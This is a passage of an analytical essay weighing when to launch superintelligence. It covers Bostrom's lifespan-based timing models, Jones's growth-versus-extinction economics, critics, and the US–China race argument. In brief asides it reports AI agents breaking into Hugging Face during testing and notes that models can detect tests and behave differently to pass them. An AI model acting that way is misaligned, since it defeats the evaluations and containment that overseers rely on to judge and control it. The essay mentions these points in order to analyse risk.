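Bostrom's own tables give slightly different waits because he describes progress by the share of the risk that research removes each year. Removing 50 percent a year corresponds to a k of 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years, and removing 10 percent to a k of 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years.

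Very slow and very fast progress both favor an early launch. At a k of 0.02, a year of research cuts a 50 percent risk by only one percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so waiting loses more than it gains. At a k of 2, research removes nearly all of the risk within two years, and further waiting gains little. The longest waits, of just under ten years, come at a k of about 0.08.

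Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,190 if k is 0.5. If k is 0.1, waiting raises it only to about 900, because 21 percent of the people alive today die before the launch, which then has a 19 percent chance of killing the rest.

Nobody knows what k is. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 did, but this is weak evidence about how fast the risk of catastrophe is falling. Developers also keep making their models more capable, which can raise the risk, so a delay helps only if safety improves fast enough to outweigh that increase.

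### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, each on top of the last: people discount future years by 3 percent a year, life after success is twice as good, and people are averse to risk. The table shows how long it is best to wait for four combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
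|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14 years |
| With 3 percent discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| And life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 27 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting matters most. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years, because most of it is so far away, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. This lowers the 97 percent threshold to 1 − 18/33, or about 44 percent with unrounded values. For someone facing a 50 percent risk that research can't reduce, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching. In Bostrom's results, discounting produces very long delays whenever the risk is high and safety progress is slow, although he says it rarely does so unless the rate is quite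 high.

The better life would be after transformative AI succeeds, the earlier it makes sense to launch it, up to a point. However good that life might be, people would still want the best chance of reaching it. If it is good enough, discounting future benefits becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom models risk aversion by giving each extra year of life less value the more years a person already has ahead. He bases the size of the effect on health economists' studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. A life 35 times as long then counts for only about 14 times as much. Leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences would still give up a certain 40 more years for a coin flip between dying today and living 103 more years, which many people with 40 years ahead of them would surely refuse to do.

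### Who can afford to wait

The best launch date depends on how long a person expects to live. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls at a rate of k = 0.1, the formula gives a wait of about 13 years for someone who expects to live 60 more years. Someone with five years left should want an immediate launch, even if the starting risk were 65 percent.

Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, and he argues that this shortens the best delay. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

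The case for delay depends partly on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence, and long delays would make more sense. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little at eighty mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

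Even now, many old people want more time. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence against the "full cup" view that old people have had enough life, but it also shows how reluctant people are to trade away time they already have.

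### Fast, then slow

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have one, but before anyone uses it widely, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid gains then, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, research reduces risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

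On these assumptions, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years of a pause and by less than a quarter over the next five, when it falls more slowly, so the best pause is usually short. If the system existed today and had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be 1.3 years, or about four if the risk fell at the faster rate during the middle period.

Bostrom's model also favors reaching that point quickly. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, and until then research removes only 5 percent of a 50 percent risk each year. If people wait the five years and then pause for 1.3, they launch at a risk of about 20 percent. If they could skip the five years and go straight to the pause, they would launch five years sooner at a risk of about 26 percent, and the model favors this option.

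That advice relies on the schedule he chose. Many of the pauses in his results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumed progress would slow down. If research on the finished system were no faster than research on its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry to build it.

The advice also assumes that developers can keep a finished system safely in the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was only testing. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous during the pause, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause, in one case from 6.3 years to 2.6. But if the danger comes from the system itself, people should slow down before they build it. Companies that had raced to build it and were only months ahead of their competitors might also find it hard to stop.

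In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is and test it as they go. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe, so at 80 percent risk it fails four tests in five on average. People launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. These benefits are small, even though Bostrom assumes that no system can fake a result. Real models sometimes detect tests and behave differently, so a dangerous one might pass most of them.

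Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy, partly because a real pause could backfire in many ways.

### Future people

Most of Bostrom's critics object that he leaves out people not yet born. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by this reasoning any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality. If one had, the people alive today might never have been born.

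Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a sensible moral outlook, and wanted to find out what follows from it alone. He had planned a matching analysis that counted future people, but says he might never write it. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

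For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the timing formula leaves out individual deaths and replaces m₀ with h, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If success would end those other dangers, the best time to launch is when p = h/(h + k). (Damon Binder published a model of this trade-off in 2021, and economists have studied a related one between growth and extinction.) With a starting risk of 50 percent and a k of 0.1, the earlier formula gave a wait of 9.5 years. If h is 0.1 percent a year, the wait becomes 39 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent. If h is 1 percent, the wait is 17 years.

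Few people care only about themselves or only about the species. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, someone who cared only about their own lifespan would wait eight months, for a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The tenth is arbitrary, but the result shows that the case for hurrying is fragile, because near the date that maximizes life expectancy, waiting longer reduces it relatively little and makes humanity much safer.

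Another reader, defending Bostrom, cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues as evidence about how much people care about future generations. Most participants did not think that human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people, but a large majority did when the researchers told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. The second result seems more relevant here, because anyone who expects superintelligence to bring 1,400-year lives already believes in a very good future.

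### What people want

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, argues that Bostrom also gets living people wrong. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks they would reject even 1 percent and ask what he had been smoking. He considers it paternalistic to tell such people that they are confused about what they want and then risk their lives to give them something else. (He also faults Bostrom for not discussing consent.)

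Surveys suggest that he is at least partly right. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 whether they would want medical treatments that let them live to 120, 56 percent said no and 38 percent said yes, though about two-thirds thought most other people would want them.

Defenders of the argument can reply that people adjust their wishes to what seems possible. In the dragon story, hardly anyone campaigns against the dragon until a missile looks feasible. People may also picture a long life as a long old age. But someone can want a thousand years of healthy life and still refuse to risk the next forty years for it. In Bostrom's model, a preference for longer life implies a willingness to gamble for it, but there is little evidence that people would take gambles this large.

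People also want things that average lifespan doesn't measure. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, mentioned happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already can't explain how their own devices work. He also argues that concerns for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. This argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

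Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then say he was only exploring one perspective. But philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, and doing so isn't dishonest. Häggström's worry about how others will use the paper is more reasonable. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy to support acceleration and drop the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

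In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some readers worried about futures in which a few people, or the AI itself, kept everyone else alive in misery or servitude. Including even a small chance of that would lower the acceptable risk. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his thresholds suggest.

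### Other ways to save the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence rushed out to save patients would kill them instead. They recommend brain preservation to anyone who wants to live long enough to benefit from future medicine. A company cools or chemically fixes the brain soon after death, in the hope that later technology can revive the person. Yudkowsky and Soares say this offers a better chance of survival than a rogue superintelligence and endangers nobody else.

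Brain preservation would weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose everyone who died before the launch had a 50 percent chance of revival if it succeeded. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a k of 0.1, the best wait would rise from 9.5 years to about 18, because people who died during the wait might still be revived.

Nobody has revived a preserved person, so any estimate of the odds of revival is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and on that assumption even a 5 percent chance of revival is better than the odds of surviving it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20 percent would need to be much more confident that preservation works to prefer it to building AI.

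Bostrom is more hopeful about cryonics than most doctors would be. He thinks there is a fair chance that current methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, and may have done so for decades, but he doubts whether people will use them. Organizations worldwide have preserved only a few hundred people, and several thousand more have signed up, while about 62 million people die each year. Cryonics is a reasonable answer to the argument from delay for an individual who badly wants to live, but almost none of the people dying this year will benefit from it unless attitudes change very quickly.

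Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines, and narrow AI systems that speed up research without being generally smarter than people. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining lifetime from 40 years to 80, the 9.5-year wait would lengthen to nearly 16 years. Bostrom agrees with the principle, and writes that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

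One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging without superintelligence, even though he admits that this could change the answer considerably. This matters because his main figures compare superintelligence with a world where medicine doesn't improve. Bostrom replied that research on aging has made slow progress, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause as late as possible, once the most useful AI short of superintelligence exists.

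Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in the United States, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. Anyone hoping to live much past 100 needs a treatment that slows aging, not just cures for particular diseases, and there is no good evidence on whether people could develop such a treatment in time without superintelligence.

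## How much extinction risk could economic growth justify?

AI might bring much greater wealth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction that wealth could justify. In his simplest model, running an advanced AI system raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. People choose how long to run it, then switch it off and keep the standard of living they have reached.

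The answer depends on how much good extra money does people who already have plenty. Jones uses a utility function, a formula for how well off a person is at a given level of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1.

Here c is yearly consumption, with the present US average counted as 1, and death has a utility of 0. The curvature γ controls how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The constant ū adds value for being alive. Jones chose it to match a common American valuation of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, which is about $250,000 for each remaining year, or six times yearly consumption. This requires a ū of 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

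Each additional year of running AI raises people's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

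| Curvature (γ) | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. How long people should use it depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should never start in any of the paper's three cases, because using the AI is worthwhile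 only while a year of life is worth less than five times a person's annual consumption, and it is already worth six times.

### The limit to what wealth can buy

Now replace the yearly risk with a single gamble. Everyone dies with probability x, and otherwise consumption rises tenfold at once. Utility today is 6, so the gamble breaks even when

(1 − x) × u(10) = 6, so x = 1 − 6 ÷ u(10).

With logarithmic utility, u(10) is 6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3, and the highest acceptable risk is about 28 percent. With a curvature of 2, u(10) is 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, which gives 13 percent. With a curvature of 3 it is 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495, which gives about 8 percent. Larger fortunes make a big difference only in the logarithmic case:

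| Curvature (γ) | Tenfold consumption | Thousandfold | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 percent | 53.5 percent | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 13.0 percent | 14.3 percent | 14.3 percent |
| 3 | 7.6 percent | 7.7 percent | 7.7 percent |

When curvature is above 1, the part of the formula that depends on consumption shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility can never exceed ū. With a curvature of 2, people have 6 units of utility now and can never have more than 7. They would lose all 6 in an extinction and can gain at most 1 from growth, so taking the risk makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 7. With a curvature of 3, they can gain at most half a unit, and the chance must be below 1 in 13.

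Jones's fuller model has lower caps because it assumes consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. In that model, even immediate infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only about 7 percent with a curvature of 2 and 2.6 percent with a curvature of 3.

These caps apply to gaining more of what money can already buy. AI might also provide things nobody can buy today, such as a reliable cure for depression, which could raise the caps.

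### When AI also saves lives

Longer life could raise the acceptable extinction risk the most. Suppose that in the fuller model AI increases growth to 10 percent a year and also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with a curvature of 3.

Money accounts for little of the jump. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Adding a death rate of 1 percent makes a constant stream of well-being worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67 years, so people could accept a 25 percent risk of extinction (1 − 50/67) for the longer lives alone. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Bostrom's model of lifespans relies on the same effect, with a far larger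 gain.

Giving more weight to the future can push the answer either way. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited gain. If AI also halves the death rate, and the population therefore grows faster forever, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent. In another example from Jones, the number of births is fixed and doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results depend on adding up well-being across everyone who will ever live, so a larger population counts as a larger benefit.

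All these thresholds compare using AI with never using it. Jones notes that waiting could be better than either if the risk falls in the meantime. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Tom Houlden extended the model to calculate the best length of pause. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in those results and said that, with the error corrected, pausing for some time was the best choice in certain cases.

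### Paying for safety

People could also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones again values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year, if the money removes the whole risk. The argument gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue similarly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics.

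Nobody knows how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. In a draft from March 2025, Jones assumed a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He assumed that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend in his model was 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount was zero because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little.

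The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending that much would cost the average American about $134,000 over ten years and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000. The model seems to count one year of spending instead of ten. If it counted all ten, the best amount to spend in this baseline would be zero. But the median AI researcher in one version of Katja Grace's survey put the risk at 5 percent. With that figure and Jones's other assumptions, spending several percent of GDP a year would still be worthwhile.

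In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner go further, finding that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. The planner might refuse to build transformative AI at all unless the risk could be reduced to zero. The main exception is when utility has no upper limit, as in Jones's logarithmic case.

Safety work also needs computing power, which AI companies could divert from customers or from research on more capable models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that spends only 5 percent of its computing power on safety and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51 percent, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the risk starts at 25 percent, it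 falls to 14 percent. Gan based the scenario on people's judgments of the risk, so the exact numbers mean little, but the loss of service is small compared with the reduction in risk. But 51 percent is still far above what Jones's main results allow with a curvature of 2 or 3.

### Growing out of danger

Jones compares AI with a world that faces no other extinction risk, but nuclear weapons already exist and people can already engineer viruses. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) therefore distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it.

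Faster progress can reduce state risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development that carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and lasts a century at the present pace. The total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 4.9 percent. If progress stopped halfway, the yearly risk would continue indefinitely, and a catastrophe would become almost certain in the long run.

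Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to pass because of the same diminishing returns that limit Jones's gamble. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Under the best policy, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature is above 1, because otherwise the risk never falls fast enough.

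The gain from faster growth can be small. In their illustration, the risk of extinction is now 0.1 percent a year and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. An AI system that produced the jump would therefore reduce the chance of survival overall if it had more than about a 1.1 percent chance of killing everyone.

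That chance would be a transition risk, and going faster may not reduce it. In Jones's model, the total risk incurred in reaching a given level of technology is the same however quickly people get there. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster increases the risk.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely. But the safest rate could be above zero and still below today's. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner said their results were not an argument against regulating risky technology, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

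The 2024 model assumes that governments regulate well and that all technologies speed up together, but AI might speed up weapons more than defenses. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries afraid of being conquered will build dangerous technology however rich they are. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward* by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that the earlier model treated consumption as the source of danger, while the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 model largely answers this objection by making technology the source.

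### How far to trust the numbers

Jones calls his yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". He chose 10 percent growth, five times the long-run American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best plan from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

Other people's risk estimates don't settle the matter either, because whether they fall below Jones's limit depends on the medical gains assumed. With a curvature of 2 and no medical gains, the limit is about 7 percent even if wealth becomes infinite. The researchers' median of 5 percent is below that, but Amodei's 25 percent, which covers more than extinction, is far above it. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 30 percent, which is above both estimates.

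The curvature is uncertain too, because economists have no data on people a thousand times richer than today's Americans. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research, which would cap the acceptable extinction risk in the one-off gamble at 25 percent.

The formula also gives implausible results for poor people. With a curvature of 2, utility falls below zero when someone consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average. With a curvature of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Taken literally, this means billions of people would be better off dead, and hardly any of them would agree. So the curvatures that make the model cautious can't describe everyone. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because extra money does more for them.

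That reason disappears if the money goes to someone else. If one person in ten receives all the gains and the curvature is 2, even unlimited wealth for that tenth raises average utility only from 6 to 6.1 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7), and the cap on acceptable extinction risk falls from 14 percent to 1.6 percent. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites research showing that automation can increase inequality because owners of capital take a larger share of the gains. Ruan also objects that models like Jones's leave out agency, relationships and meaning. Jones's formula would assign very high utility to people who lived in luxury but had no say over their future.

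Finally, Jones values the loss from extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Economists usually derive the value of a life from what people would pay to avoid small risks, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, economists value a life at $10 million. But people's choices about such small risks are weak evidence of what they would accept in exchange for a 1-in-3 chance of death.

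In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that taking their view could lower the acceptable risk. Leigh considers extinction worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. How much worse depends heavily on how much future lives are discounted. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. On a person-affecting view, the loss of future generations does not make extinction any worse.

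## The argument that a rival will build it first

Bostrom and Jones both assume that somebody can choose when humanity gets advanced AI, but if one country or company waits, a rival may build it anyway. Many people who take the dangers seriously support building AI for this reason. They argue that they should build it first because someone will build it soon whatever they do, and victory for a dictatorship or a reckless competitor would be worse than the risk of building it themselves.

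The argument can work even if AI is very dangerous. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. A country that refuses to build it still faces that risk, and its rival gets to shape the world in the other 80 percent of cases.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind this reasoning. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is fairly near. The others are that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that some other country is already racing or likely to start.

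### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled the Nazis knew that Germany still had excellent scientists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The following spring Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in England, calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235. They could see no defense against a German bomb except the threat to retaliate with another.

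Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, reasoned the same way. He disliked using science to make weapons, but thought only an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using a German one. He moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944.

In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists carried on with a much smaller reactor project, so the Allies were no longer racing a rival to the bomb. The Allies found good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team went through papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, had more than 100,000 workers.

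Rotblat heard late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to go home. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready. In a 1985 essay he explained why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

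Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, the project already had a rival to replace Germany.

Fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start work on one, given what people outside Germany could know in 1939. That reason no longer applied after 1944, but by then the project had other purposes and was hard to stop. People who build something dangerous because of a rival would do well to decide in advance what evidence about the rival would make them stop.

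OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### The American and Chinese positions

On September 10, 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he did not, but he did worry about losing the race to China, which he put about a year behind, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. Three days later he said of the American lead, "frankly, I want to keep it that way", and Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any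 form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Amodei takes the risks much more seriously but still accepts part of the argument. He wrote in September that not building AI may deprive humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He had written in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He singled out China because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state and is the country most likely to overtake the United States.

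He thinks a large American lead would make caution possible. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were about even, both would find it rational to keep pushing ahead. He therefore wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to use some of the resulting lead to slow down.

The Chinese government rejected this. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as further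 proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI".

Amodei's plan eventually needs China's cooperation, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what that cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. It may still be possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles while the West was restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But China has less reason to accept a slowdown that would leave it permanently behind.

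Chinese officials have their own version of this fear. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that American models that can find security flaws on a large scale threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reported. Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The White House said the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026).

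### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's finding of an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The article suggests adding two months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months.

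Official testers got similar results earlier in the year. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that a US government center put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese models that anyone can download four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

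Other measures suggest that the gap between the US and China is very small. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead in March. In October, Inc. Russia reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at about 3 percent, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year.

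These figures conflict less than they seem, because a small difference in test scores can represent months of work. A DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one test and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, so that test has little room to show a difference. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the best American model scored 65 in November and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The estimates in months are more useful here because the race argument is about time, and none of them supports Trump's figure of a year.

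### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each work carefully or rush. An AI built carefully has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and a rushed one has a 25 percent chance. If only one developer rushes, it finishes first; otherwise each is equally likely to finish first. Each developer values finishing first with a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0.

The best choice depends on how the developer values a safe victory by the rival. If it is worth 0.2 and both work carefully, each can expect 0.95 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.57. A developer who rushes alone gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The other values follow in the same way:

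| Your choice | Rival's win worth 0.2, rival careful | Rival's win worth 0.2, rival rushes | Rival's win worth 0.8, rival careful | Rival's win worth 0.8, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Rush | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

If the rival's win is worth 0.2, a developer does better by rushing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore rush and get 0.45 each, although they would get 0.57 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

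If the rival's win is worth 0.8, a developer who expects the rival to be careful should be careful too. Mutual care is then stable, as it is whenever the rival's win is worth more than about 0.58. But mutual rushing is also stable at 0.8, because a developer who expects the rival to rush still does better by rushing. The two developers need some way to trust each other to be careful.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the usual description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". If the 0.8 case is closer to the truth, a treaty would mainly have to reassure each side about the other, which is easier than getting them to act against their interests.

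On this scale, 0 means that everyone dies, so someone who values a Chinese victory at 0.2 thinks it would be four-fifths as bad as human extinction. More than a billion people live under the Chinese government now, and very few of them would rather be dead. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be far worse than present-day China, so a low value could be right. But people who make the race argument rarely compare a Chinese victory directly with extinction.

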